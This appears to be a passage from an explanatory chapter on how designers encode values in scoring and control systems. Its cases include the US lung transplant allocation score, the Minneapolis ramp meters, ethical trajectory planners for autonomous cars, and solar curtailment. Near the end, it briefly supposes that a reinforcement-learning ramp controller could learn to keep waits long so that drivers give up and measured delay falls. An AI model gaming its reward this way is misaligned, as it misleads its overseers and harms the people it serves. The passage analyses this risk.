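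The city should therefore ask readers of the letters whether they have ever stayed with relatives because they had no home, since the answer is likely to be more useful than their age or race. It should recruit enough readers who have, and keep every reader's label so that later designers can combine the labels differently. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* presents consensus recommendations that dataset makers also record who chose the labels and how they produced them, and flag any that depended on individual discretion or a proxy.

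### Data under a community's control

Better labelling still leaves control of the data with whoever collected them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, kept control of its own data. It has digitised about 1,000 hours of speech in te reo Māori, the Māori language, from more than 30 years of recordings. According to The Spinoff's *reclaiming the future*, it trains its models only on material that people contributed with full consent, and contributors keep ownership. Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that Te Hiku's speech recognition is 92 per cent accurate for te reo Māori and 82 per cent accurate for bilingual speech.

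Te Hiku shares its work under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship. The licence prohibits using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. It permits outside partnerships, and the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that every product must benefit Māori people. Te Hiku Media's terms for Kaituhi, a tool built on its speech recognition, leave guardianship of a recording with the person or body that submitted it. That guardian may let others use the recording, including to improve the service, if the customs attached to the recording allow this. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Papa Reo, a platform on which Te Hiku wants smaller Indigenous communities to build language tools without giving up their data.

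A community can also withhold a finished model. A university researcher named Keegan decided not to publicly release a Māori voice model and began discussing its future with three iwi, or tribes. An article reposted by Telkom University quotes him as saying, "Guardianship of this needs to sit with them."

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published broader guidance in 2019, the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. It wrote them in response to open-data standards that focus mainly on whether other people can find and reuse a dataset. Under CARE, a community may publish its data or refuse to, and researchers should be able to show how their work benefits the community. The principles are not legally binding. A licence can turn them into terms that users must accept, but that does not recover recordings a company has already copied from the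 web.

It may also be unclear who can consent. The Spinoff quotes a speaker named Shedlock, who calls individual ownership of data a Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea because information about a family or tribe belongs to many people. One person's permission to use a recording of her grandmother might therefore not be enough.

Applicants for housing have no broadcaster or tribe to hold their letters, so the city could give that role to a panel of applicants. The panel would have the power to allow the letters to be used to find families in danger, and to refuse them to landlords, the police or a company that wants to train another product.

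## Setting the weights between competing goals

A designer with good data and a sound target usually still has more than one goal to balance. The usual tool is a weighted sum, like the one that combined risk and waiting time in the housing score. The designer scores every option on each goal, typically from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by that goal's weight, and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

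Suppose a pair of donor lungs could go to either of two patients. Patient A scores 0.9 on urgency and 0.2 on proximity to the donor, while patient B scores 0.6 and 0.9. A leads by 0.76 to 0.66 if urgency has a weight of 0.8 and proximity 0.2, but B leads by 0.75 to 0.55 if the weights are equal.

The scale used to calculate each score matters as much as the weight. Suppose the proximity score falls evenly from 1 at the donor's hospital to 0 at 1,000 miles, so A is 800 miles away and B is 100. If the designers extend the scale to reach 0 at 5,000 miles, A's proximity score becomes 0.84 and B's 0.98. With the weights still equal, A now leads by 0.87 to 0.79.

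A weighted sum also lets a high score on one goal make up for a low score on another. Constraints, such as a rule against transplanting lungs too large for the patient's chest, therefore have to stay outside the sum.

### The analytic hierarchy process

Few people can say whether urgency deserves a weight of 0.55 or 0.6. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, asks them something easier: which of two goals matters more, and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). Suppose someone thinks urgency is twice as important as survival after the transplant and four times as important as proximity, and that survival is twice as important as proximity. Each row below compares one goal with all three:

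| | Urgency | Survival | Proximity | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4/7 (57%) |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2/7 (29%) |
| Proximity | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/7 (14%) |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. Dividing each mean by their total, 3.5, gives the weights. (Saaty's own calculation is more elaborate but gives the same answer here.)

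These answers are consistent because two times two is four. If the person had said urgency was eight times as important as proximity, the answers would conflict, and the calculation would return compromise weights of about 64, 26 and 10 per cent. Users of the method calculate a consistency ratio to detect the worst conflicts, but the ratio can't identify which answer the person would take back.

Another weakness of AHP is that it turns words into numbers, and someone who calls urgency "strongly" more important than proximity may not realise that this can give it five times the weight. The questions also don't say how much of each goal is at stake. People can't sensibly compare urgency with proximity without knowing whether a mile of travel is being weighed against a day of life or a year. When analysts use AHP to score the options as well as the goals, adding a third option can reverse the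 order of the first two. The designers of the American lung score avoided that problem by using AHP only for the goals.

### What the old lung rules favoured

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States. Under the lung rules it introduced in November 2017, a computer sorted candidates for an adult donor's lungs into 36 classes by distance, age and blood type. Within most classes it ranked them by the lung allocation score, which ran from 0 to 100 and combined urgency with expected survival after a transplant. Nobody in a lower class could overtake anyone in a higher one. A desperately ill candidate with a score of 90 whose hospital was 251 nautical miles from the donor therefore ranked below a candidate with a score of 30 who was just inside the 250-mile circle. (A nautical mile is about 1.15 ordinary miles, and all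 distances in the rest of this case are in nautical miles.)

In 2018 the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the contractor that ran OPTN, decided to replace such classes with a single weighted score for each candidate. It first wanted to know what weights the old rules implied. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) estimated these weights in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, treating the old rankings as revealed preferences. They took 6,466 ranked lists from 2018, with an average of 402 candidates each, and found the weighted sum that best reproduced the rankings.

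In that sum, each point of the lung allocation score added 0.040 and each mile of distance subtracted 0.007. Being 143 miles closer therefore counted as much as 25 points of medical priority. To measure an attribute's importance, the researchers multiplied its coefficient by its full range in the data. Distances ran up to 4,415 miles, so proximity could change a candidate's total by up to 30.9. All the attributes together could change it by up to 38.4, so proximity made up about 81 per cent of the total importance.

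Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, warns that proximity's 81 per cent share depends on comparing a candidate at the donor's hospital with one so far away that a transplant might not be feasible. If the comparison stops at 1,000 miles, the same coefficients give proximity about 48 per cent, which still makes it the most important attribute. The 81 per cent also describes only the effect of the rules, and the people who drew the circles had never chosen a weight for distance.

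### Asking 196 people

In the late summer of 2020, OPTN invited anyone with an interest in transplants to complete an AHP exercise online. Alcorn reports that 196 people took part, spending an average of eight minutes on it. Of these, 44 per cent were transplant hospital professionals and 31 per cent were in the patient category. Most of the people in that category had already received a transplant or were related to someone who had, so people still waiting for lungs were a small minority.

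Because the professionals outnumbered everyone else, Alcorn also calculated a result in which six groups, including patients, hospital professionals and the general public, counted equally. That version is the "community" column here, beside the implied weights of the old rules, the lung committee's own answers to the exercise and the weights that OPTN finally adopted:

| Goal | Old rules | Community, 2020 | Committee, 2020 | Adopted, March 2023 |
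|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival without a transplant) | 7% | 18% | 27.67% | 25% |
| Survival after a transplant | 3% | 19% | 9.95% | 25% |
| Access for under-18s | 4% | 22% | 25.59% | 20% |
| Biology (candidates who are hard to match) | 5% | 18% | 19.7% | 15% |
| Past living organ donors | none | 11% | 9.01% | 5% |
| Placement efficiency (mainly distance) | 81% | 10% | 8.62% | 10% |

The 4 per cent weight on age under the old rules worked against young children, who ranked behind adults for adult donors' lungs. Alcorn's version of this comparison gives the committee's weight on biology as 10 per cent, which appears to be a misprint because the committee's weights then add up to only 91. OPTN (2020), in the summary of the committee's September meeting, gives 19.7 per cent, which brings the total to 100.5. That figure also fits Alcorn's statement elsewhere that the committee put 54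 per cent of the weight on equity, meaning biology, children and past donors.

The groups differed most over how to weigh urgency against survival after a transplant. The old lung allocation score gave urgency two-thirds of the weight and survival one-third. When asked directly about this balance, the general public gave urgency 36 per cent and survival 64 per cent. Hospital professionals stayed closest to the old score, with 56 per cent for urgency and 44 per cent for survival, but every group wanted survival to count for more than it did under that score. One participant argued that a death within a year of a transplant is worse than a death on the waiting list if somebody else could have lived longer with the same lungs. Another preferred to put the sickest first because urgency is easier to measure than future survival.

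Part of this disagreement came from the wording. The exercise defined survival as living for one year after the transplant, and several participants objected. One wrote that "one year survival should not be the goal of lung transplant". Committee members had answered the question as written, but at their meeting on 21 October they said they would have answered differently about long-term survival (OPTN, 2020). The chair remarked that recipients almost always live for a year, so the measure does little to distinguish between candidates.

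At that meeting, UNOS staff translated the weights into exchange rates. Under the old rules, having one fewer expected day of life on the waiting list was worth as much as being 1.2 miles closer to the donor. Under the community's weights it was worth 27.2 miles, and under the committee's, 47. One member found these figures unsettling and would have answered differently if the exercise had included numbers. Staff had considered a discrete choice experiment, which asks people to choose between detailed cases and can also be used to model each person's judgments, but they thought it would work less well with patients. AHP was easier to complete, but it didn't show participants the exchange rates their answers implied. Some patients still found the exercise stressful and felt they were playing God.

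### Working backwards from outcomes

OPTN committees usually picked weights, simulated the results and adjusted the weights until they liked the results. A team from MIT and UNOS offered the committee a way to start from the results instead. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a dashboard where users enter the outcomes they want and an algorithm finds the weights that come closest to producing them.

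In one example, the user asked for as few deaths as possible, a median transport distance of at most 200 miles, and a transplant rate for children under 12 at least as high as before. The algorithm returned weights that cut simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932 while meeting both conditions. Each full simulation is slow, so the team used machine learning to speed up the search and give users an answer within seconds. With this method, committee members can argue about deaths and distances, which they understand, instead of percentages in a formula.

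The team used the same tool to draw a trade-off curve between deaths on the waiting list and median distance. For each limit on median distance, they searched for the weights that led to the fewest deaths without widening differences in transplant rates between groups. Some points on the curve had the same median distance as the old rules but over 100 fewer deaths a year, so the old rules were inefficient however much importance one gave to distance.

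Along the curve, fewer deaths meant longer journeys. The curve bent where placement efficiency had a weight of about 10 per cent. Below that, lungs travelled further without saving many more people, and above it deaths rose quickly. The committee chose 10 per cent. Such a bend helps because people who disagree about how much extra travel is justified to save a life may still agree to stop there. Choosing the weight is still a judgment, though. Someone who thinks any avoidable death outweighs any flight would accept a lower weight to save even a few more people, while a surgeon who worries about crashes might want a higher one. A committee member told colleagues that a team from his centre had died flying to collect an organ.

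*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) presented the proposal to OPTN's Board in December 2021, and the new score took effect on 9 March 2023.

### The blood type error

People with type O blood can safely receive lungs only from type O donors, but patients of every blood type can receive type O lungs. Without priority, type O candidates can therefore lose compatible lungs to people with more options. Some committee members had worried about this in November 2020. OPTN (2020) records that the AHP results gave all biological factors together less weight than the old system gave blood type alone.

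Papalexopoulos and colleagues generated 10,000 policies with random weights and compared lung transplant rates by blood type. As the weight on biology rose, type O candidates received more transplants, everyone else received fewer, and the overall gap between blood types could grow. The committee used this analysis to help justify a low weight of 5 per cent for blood type, within the 15 per cent for biology. But the simulation behind the blood type weight contained an error. Once the score was in use, type O candidates had less access to lungs than before, and OPTN corrected the blood type points on 27 September 2023.

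The correction left the weight at 5 per cent but changed how candidates earned the points. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), type O candidates then received all 5 points, type B candidates 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. These awards were generous compared with the rest of the biology score. A candidate whose antibodies rule out half of all donors gets only 0.45 of the 5 points available for antibodies, because that formula gives nearly all its points only to candidates whom almost no donor would suit.

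The correction helped less than OPTN wanted. At its October 2025 meeting, the committee was still looking for ways to raise the transplant rate for type O candidates (OPTN, 2025). *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review from February 2026, found that these candidates remained at a disadvantage, as did those with many antibodies and those whose hospitals turn down more offers.

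The review of the new score was favourable overall. Transplants had increased, deaths on the waiting list had fallen, and access appeared to have improved for women and short candidates, who need smaller lungs. However, other things changed over the same years, so these comparisons over time can't show how much of the improvement came from the weights. Lungs also travelled further, and more of them went to patients out of turn.

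### More weight on distance in 2026

Local organisations recover organs and offer them to hospitals in the order of the ranked list. Sometimes they skip ahead, usually to place an organ quickly, which OPTN calls allocation out of sequence. They allocated about 15 per cent of lungs this way in 2024. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, linked the growth of this practice to the new score, which often put patients from many distant hospitals near the top of the list. The Board told the committee to address the practice before doing any more work on blood type.

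OPTN (2025), the summary of the committee's meeting on 17 November, describes a simulation of the option that the Board later chose, which gave placement efficiency a weight of 15 per cent and used a steeper scale for distance. In the simulation, lungs travelled about 100 miles less, and the first 25 places on a typical list included 14 hospitals instead of 16. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Children and the shortest candidates might receive slightly fewer transplants. A representative of the registry that runs the simulations warned that disadvantages multiply for someone who is both short and type O, and that height differences affect women most.

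Twelve members voted to leave the score unchanged and keep monitoring, because allocation out of sequence was already falling. One argued that distance wasn't the real cause of delay. Each hospital has an hour to answer a first offer and 30 minutes for every further patient, so working through the top 20 places could take 11 hours even if all the hospitals were close together. Nine members chose the 15 per cent option as a fallback in case the Board insisted on a change, and three abstained. HRSA's representative called out-of-sequence allocation a prevalent failure to comply with policy, and said it had affected about 90 per cent of patients on the waiting list. A member asked for data on whether being skipped made those patients more likely to die, to weigh against the risks of the change.

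Three days later the Board adopted the option as an emergency measure. OPTN (2025) records the vote as 30 to 2, and OPTN (2026) describes the decision as a response to an HRSA directive. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms the new weights, which applied from 7 May 2026. Placement efficiency rose from 10 to 15 per cent, and the other weights all shrank in proportion, with urgency and survival each falling from 25 to 23.61 per cent.

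The new distance scale widened the gap between near and distant candidates far more than the new weight did. Under the formulas in OPTN's *Update*, a candidate 200 miles from the donor used to get about 8.7 points for distance, and one 1,000 miles away about 7.2. They now get about 13.0 and 3.8, so the gap has grown sixfold, from 1.5 points to 9.2. Raising the weight alone would have widened it only to 2.3.

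Suppose the nearer candidate can expect to live 200 days of the next year without a transplant, and the two are otherwise alike. The distant candidate now ranks first only if she can expect 68 days or fewer, down from 166.

Patients' groups objected to both the change and the way the Board made it. In February the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 other organisations, wrote to HRSA and OPTN to complain that the Board had acted without consulting patients and against the committee's unanimous advice. The letter also states that modelling shows the change will harm survival on the waiting list. The simulation doesn't establish such harm, but it doesn't rule it out either. In June the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026) told OPTN that it strongly opposed the policy and found too little evidence for either the change or the emergency procedure.

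RT Magazine reports on another study, published in *CHEST*, in which researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University found that location still had a significant effect on access to lungs under the new score. They also modelled the heavier weight on distance and concluded that it pushes hard-to-match patients, including those with type O blood, further down the list.

Public comment opened only after the emergency policy took effect. The comment period closed on 3 July 2026, and while it was open the Lung Transplant Foundation counted nearly 350 comments sent through its website. The policy expires in May 2027 unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it.

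### What the public decided and what experts decided

The 2020 exercise seems to have influenced the general shape of the score. In a paper on the new system, Valapour traces the weights on biology and patient access (children and past donors) to several rounds of preference analysis. The committee wanted further simulations before it set the other three weights. One of these, the 10 per cent for placement efficiency, matched the community's answer exactly, although the committee justified it by the bend in the trade-off curve.

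The adopted score weights urgency and survival equally. The community's weights were also nearly equal, but the committee's original answers had favoured urgency by almost three to one. It is hard to say whether the public persuaded the committee, because the adopted score measures survival over five years instead of one, and members had said this change would affect their answers. The score also gives past living donors a weight of 5 per cent, although ten of the fifteen members in an informal poll had wanted to give them no priority in lung allocation.

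The committee chose the scales as well as the weights, so a day of life counts differently before and after a transplant even though the two goals have equal weights. Under the 2023 weights, points for survival after a transplant rise evenly, by about 5 for each expected year, while points for urgency rise along a steep curve. For a candidate expected to live 300 days without a transplant, losing one of those days adds as many points as gaining 1.2 days of expected life afterwards. For a candidate expected to live 50 days, it adds as many as gaining nearly 11. The curve puts the sickest patients well ahead, which is much closer to what hospital professionals wanted than the equal weights of 25 per cent suggest.

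The 196 participants had no say over these curves. OPTN's committee had spent 2019 and much of 2020 choosing the goals and building the scales, and participants judged only how much each goal should count relative to the others. Alcorn reminded the committee that the exercise was not a public opinion survey, and UNOS staff said that informed participants mattered more than a large sample. That is a reasonable defence of a small consultation, but these participants were not informed about the scales, which strongly affected who would get the lungs.

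A committee can put such choices to the public in a form people can judge. It could describe the two candidates, 200 and 1,000 miles from the donor, and ask how much sicker the more distant one should have to be to go first. If most people said 150 days, the designers would know that the 2023 score was close to what the public wanted and the 2026 score was not. The committee could ask this before the designers set the weight or the curve.

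## Writing values into control systems

The lung score produces a ranked list only when a donor appears, whereas a control system keeps measuring and adjusting, in a cycle that engineers call a feedback loop. A ramp meter, for example, is a traffic light on a motorway entrance ramp that lets cars join one or two at a time. Sensors in the road count the traffic, and the controller lengthens or shortens the red light in response. This changes the traffic, which the sensors then count again.

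Some controllers look ahead before they act. In model predictive control, the controller uses a model to predict what different sequences of actions would lead to over a short future period. It then picks the sequence with the lowest total cost that stays within set limits:

minimise *J* = Σ [*w*₁*c*₁(*x*ₙ, *u*ₙ) + … + *w*ₘ*c*ₘ(*x*ₙ, *u*ₙ)], summed over the steps *n* = 0, 1, …, *N* − 1,

subject to *x*ₙ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₙ, *u*ₙ), with every *x*ₙ and *u*ₙ inside its permitted range.

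Here *x* is the state of the process, such as the length of each queue, and *u* is what the controller can vary, such as the red time. The model *f* predicts the next state, each *c* is a cost, and each *w* is its weight. The controller carries out only the first action in the sequence, then measures the state again and repeats the calculation.

The costs and weights carry values in the same way as any weighted sum, and the permitted ranges are constraints. The horizon *N*, which is how far ahead the controller looks, is easier to overlook. Suppose that letting 60 waiting cars onto the motorway at once would save 120 vehicle-minutes over the next five minutes but start a jam that adds 400 vehicle-minutes of delay over the following half-hour. A controller with a five-minute horizon would let them on, and one with a 35-minute horizon would hold them back. The choice of *x* matters even more,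 because a controller cannot account for anything missing from it. If the only sensors are on the motorway, the controller ignores delays to people queuing on the ramp. If the sensors count vehicles, it gives a bus with 40 passengers the same weight as a car with one.

### A goal or a limit

Suppose 300 drivers join a motorway at a busy ramp and 50 at a small one further along, and the controller has two plans to choose from:

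| | Wait at the busy ramp | Wait at the small ramp | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 800 vehicle-minutes |
| Plan 2 | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 950 vehicle-minutes |

A controller that minimises total delay picks plan 1. If the designers add a rule that nobody may wait more than four minutes, the controller has to pick plan 2, which increases total delay by 150 vehicle-minutes. The 300 drivers each wait a minute and a half longer so that the other 50 each wait six minutes less.

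The designers could instead treat avoiding long waits as a goal to trade against others, for instance by adding a penalty of one vehicle-minute for every minute a driver waits beyond four. Plan 1's total is then 800 + 50 × 6 = 1,100, so the controller still picks plan 2. But if heavier traffic raised plan 2's total to 1,200 and left plan 1's unchanged, the controller would go back to ten-minute waits at the small ramp, which a limit would prevent. Zhang and Levinson, in *Balancing Efficiency and Equity of Ramp Meters*, call minimising total travel time the most efficient but least equitable objective, and propose a weighted version that can amount to counting ramp delay non-linearly. Squaring each wait, a simple case of non-linear counting, gives plan 1 a total of 5,300 and plan 2 a total of 2,675.

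Limits also have weaknesses. Laufer and colleagues point out that the best solution under a constraint tends to lie right at the limit, so drivers at the small ramp may regularly wait close to four minutes even when a three-minute wait would delay other drivers very little. Sometimes no plan can satisfy every limit, for example after a crash closes two lanes, so designers have to decide in advance which limit the controller should drop first.

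### The ramp meters of Minneapolis–Saint Paul

By 2000, Minnesota's transportation department had about 430 ramp meters on 210 miles of freeway. Its controller was designed to balance the traffic entering and leaving each stretch of freeway, but did not account for how long the queues on the ramps grew. streets.mn's *Metering Motoring* (2014) recounts that some commuters waited 20 minutes or more, and that the engineers did not consider ramp delay an important measure. The chief engineer for the meters told a newspaper that he would encourage drivers with no faster route to "change jobs or change houses". A state senator, Dick Day, campaigned to switch the meters off. The engineers predicted that this would be catastrophic, but in 2000 the legislature ordered a shutdown to find out whether the meters worked.

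For the *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001), Cambridge Systematics collected data for five weeks with the meters on. Mn/DOT then switched off every meter from 16 October to 8 December. The consultants discarded the first week's data because drivers were still adjusting. They studied four freeway corridors closely and interviewed 1,500 people by telephone, half before the shutdown and half during it.

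Without meters, the freeways carried 9 per cent less traffic, and journeys on them took 22 per cent longer, or about 2.5 minutes more on a nine-mile stretch. Crashes at peak times on the metered freeways rose from 261 to 476. The consultants would have expected 377 because of darker evenings and worse weather, so they attributed an increase of 26 per cent to the shutdown. That adjustment relies on past autumns, and the experiment covered only one. Scaled up to the whole region and a full year, the estimated effects of metering were:

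| Effect of metering | Amount per year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary travel time | 25,121 hours saved | $0.2 million |
| Unexpected delay | 2.58 million hours avoided | $25.4 million |
| Crashes | 1,041 avoided | $18.2 million |
| Emissions | 1,161 tons avoided | $4.1 million |
| Fuel | 5.5 million gallons more used | −$8.0 million |

The meters did very little for average travel time, because drivers at metered ramps waited an average of 2.3 minutes, nearly as much time as they then saved on the freeway. Most of the meters' value came from fewer crashes and more predictable journeys. They also moved delay from some people to others. Only 54 per cent of peak travellers in the four corridors regularly encountered a working meter, and many of the rest lived beyond the metered area and got a faster freeway without queuing for it. Levinson and Zhang (2004), in *Evaluating Effectiveness of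 Ramp Meters*, found that on one highway the meters helped people travelling more than three exits and hurt those making shorter trips.

Both sides of the political argument were partly right, and drivers seem to have recognised this. During the shutdown, support for returning to the old metering fell from about 20 to 10 per cent, support for keeping the meters off stayed at about 20 per cent, and support for changing how they worked rose from 60 to 70 per cent. After Mn/DOT turned the meters back on with shorter red lights, support for a complete shutdown fell to about 14 per cent in 2001, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002). The Department also reports that freeway speeds fell by 5 to 10 per cent between 2000 and 2001.

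In 2002 the Minnesota Department of Transportation introduced a new ramp meter controller. The department's *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study* gives its limits: maximum waits of four minutes on local ramps and two minutes on ramps between freeways, and no queues backing up onto other roads. *Evaluation and Improvement of the Stratified Ramp Metering Algorithm Through Microscopic Simulation* (Michalopoulos, Hourdos and Xin, 2005) describes how it works. Every 30 seconds, the controller calculates how many cars each stretch of freeway can accept and divides that number among the ramps in proportion to demand. It also calculates a minimum rate for each ramp by dividing the number of cars in the queue by the maximum wait. With 20 cars waiting and a four-minute limit, the meter must release at least five a minute. If a ramp's share is below its minimum, it gets the minimum and the other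 ramps get less.

Michalopoulos and colleagues simulated the afternoon rush on six days, three on each of two freeways. Compared with the old controller, the new one cut total delay on the ramps by 63 to 81 per cent but raised the combined delay on the ramps and freeway by 31 to 133 per cent. That increase is far larger in proportion than the 150 vehicle-minutes in the invented example. On four of the six days, the combined delay was higher than with no meters. The simulation did not count crashes, so it can't show whether the capped meters were still worthwhile.

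The four-minute limit was also less strict than it looked. The controller estimates the length of the queue from the length of the ramp and how fast the meter has been releasing cars, instead of timing individual cars, so the limit protected drivers only as far as that estimate was accurate. On one simulated day, the longest wait exceeded four minutes at three of the 17 ramps and reached 7.6 minutes at one of them.

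The four-minute maximum still applied on the meters' 50th anniversary, according to the Star Tribune's *Early adopter*. But the trade-off between ramps and freeway was not fixed. In a field test described by the U.S. Department of Transportation, a later Minnesota controller that was better at finding bottlenecks as they formed improved traffic on both. Other cities have made different choices about whom to spare. Cambridge Systematics found that Detroit, for equity, metered ramps near the city centre only in the off-peak direction, and that one Seattle meter ran only in the evening peak under a compromise with neighbourhood groups.

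### A car approaching a hidden crossing

Designers of an automated vehicle have to set its priorities beforehand because there is no time to consult anyone while it is steering or braking. *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) uses a modified form of value sensitive design to do this for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing that it cannot fully see. The paper starts from values that human drivers balance, such as safety, legality and mobility, and turns them into engineering specifications.

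A parked van might hide someone who is about to step out. The controller therefore keeps a probability that a pedestrian is crossing, updates it with sensor data, and looks up the best acceleration for that probability in a policy that the designers computed in advance. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The designers' values enter through the weight they give to danger relative to delay. Suppose slowing down adds four seconds to the trip and removes the danger. If the designers count a dangerous encounter as equal to 1,000 seconds of delay, the car should slow whenever the probability is above 4/1,000, or 0.4 per cent. If they count it as 100 seconds, the car should carry on until the probability reaches 4 per cent. A very high figure would make the car crawl past every parked van, which protects pedestrians but delays its passengers and the drivers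 behind.

The team tested the controller in real time on an experimental car on a closed course. The test shows that the method can run on a real vehicle, but not that pedestrians would accept the balance it strikes.

*Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) reports a second round of design for the crossing and a separate experiment with a predictive steering controller. In the experiment, an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the ban on crossing the line is a constraint, the car has to wait behind the obstacle, perhaps for hours. If it is a cost, the car can cross when that is worth the penalty, as most human drivers would. Thornton matches constraints to deontology, which bases ethics on duties and rules, and costs to consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. The match is useful but loose,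 because a duty can have exceptions that nobody has programmed into the constraint.

### Dividing risk among road users

An autonomous car distributes risk among road users on every ordinary journey, although surveys about whom it should hit in an unavoidable crash attract more attention. For example, moving half a metre away from a lorry may bring the car half a metre closer to a cyclist. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that makes this distribution explicit. It generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on each one by multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm. The harm estimate depends on mass, speed, the angle and point of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle, and it deliberately leaves out age and sex.

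The planner compares paths using four principles:

- **Total risk:** the average risk to everyone should be low.
- **Equality:** differences in risk between people should be small.
- **Priority for the worst-off:** the greatest possible harm to anyone should be small, even if it is unlikely.
- **Responsibility:** the risk to somebody who creates the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules, counts for somewhat less, though never for nothing.

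A fifth principle, maximum acceptable risk, works as a limit. If passing a cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind. When every path exceeds the limit, the planner chooses paths by risk alone, ignoring comfort and speed, until an acceptable path is available again.

The principles can pull against each other. Take only the first two, with equal weights and invented units of risk:

| Path | Risk to car | Risk to cyclist | Average | Difference | Cost |
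|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The planner chooses B, accepting slightly more total risk to protect the cyclist. But if B weren't available, it would choose C over A, even though C puts the passengers in more danger without making the cyclist any safer. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. Setting the weight on equality below half the weight on total risk would prevent it here.

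Geisslinger and colleagues gave the principles equal weights and ran 2,000 simulated scenarios, comparing their ethical planner with a selfish one that minimised only its own car's risk. The highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the ethical planner, while the highest risks to the car itself were similar. In the crashes that happened, however, other road users suffered about as much harm with either planner. The researchers attribute this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes. They could not test the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car. They leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a "social consensus", and propose user studies of people's preferred settings as the next step towards it.

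In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that this planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, it may have exact information about where both vehicles are going, which the other driver lacks. Their predictive controller therefore also estimates how uncertain other road users are about the car's next move. They ran it in 683 simulated scenarios with three settings, which counted only the risk as seen from the car, only the risk as seen by others, or both equally.

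Compared with the selfish setting, counting both the car's own risk and other people's raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Counting only other people's risk gave the highest total risk, because it put the car in so much danger. In one merging scenario, the car took a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its path and waited for a wider one when they could not. But the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and a real car would have to estimate it.

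### Solar power at the end of the line

Household solar panels raise a similar problem about who loses output under a shared limit. When houses send surplus power into a local electricity line, the voltage rises, usually most at the end furthest from the transformer. Many inverters, the devices that connect panels to the line, automatically reduce their output when the voltage gets too high. This reduction is called curtailment. If each inverter responds only to the voltage at its own house, the last house on the line will lose the most output, even if it has the same panels as the first.

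Suppose two houses each want to export 5 kilowatts. Each kilowatt from the near house raises the voltage at the far end by 1 volt, and each kilowatt from the far house raises it by 3. Together they would raise it by 20 volts, but the limit is 14. A controller that maximises total exports would cut the far house by 2 kilowatts and leave the near one alone. Equal cuts would have to be 1.5 kilowatts each:

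| | Near house exports | Far house exports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | 5 kW | 3 kW | 8 kW |
| Cut both equally | 3.5 kW | 3.5 kW | 7 kW |

Equal cuts lower the total export by one kilowatt here, but the designers have a third option besides these two rows. They could let the controller maximise the total and pay each household for 4 kilowatts, so that both earn more than under equal cuts. The owner of the near house would still earn less than she does now, and might say that she shouldn't have to pay for her neighbour's position on the line. The neighbour could answer that he didn't choose where the company put the transformer. The designers also have to define "equal" when the panels differ, since cutting everyone by the same percentage leaves the household with the biggest roof exporting the most.

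### Controllers that change what they measure

People change their behavior in response to control systems. In *Estimation of Demand Response to Ramp Metering*, Zhang and Levinson used the shutdown of Minnesota's ramp meters to show that metering led drivers to put off short non-work trips until the meters were off. Earlier studies had treated demand as fixed.

Leaving out drivers who give up can make a controller look better than it is. Under plan 1 in the invented example, 50 drivers wait ten minutes each at the small ramp. If 20 of them give up, the controller's records omit them and show total delay falling from 800 to 600 vehicle-minutes, an improvement of a quarter.

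If the controller uses a fixed formula, an engineer may eventually notice that long waits at small ramps are driving people away. The risk is greater if the controller learns by reinforcement, adjusting its own rule by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. If the reward rises as total delay falls, the controller could learn to keep waits long at small ramps because they drive people away, even though nobody chose that policy. Laufer and colleagues describe the general mistake as treating repeated decisions as independent when each one alters the conditions for the next.

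A better model of drivers' behaviour would help the designers predict the effect, but they would still have to decide whether a cancelled trip should count against the system's performance, and by how much. Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz call such problems hard choices. They argue that mathematics alone can't settle what counts as a safe system when the people it affects disagree, and that developers need to give those people ways to raise problems during design and use. They see deliberation as part of the aim of AI safety, not only a means to it.

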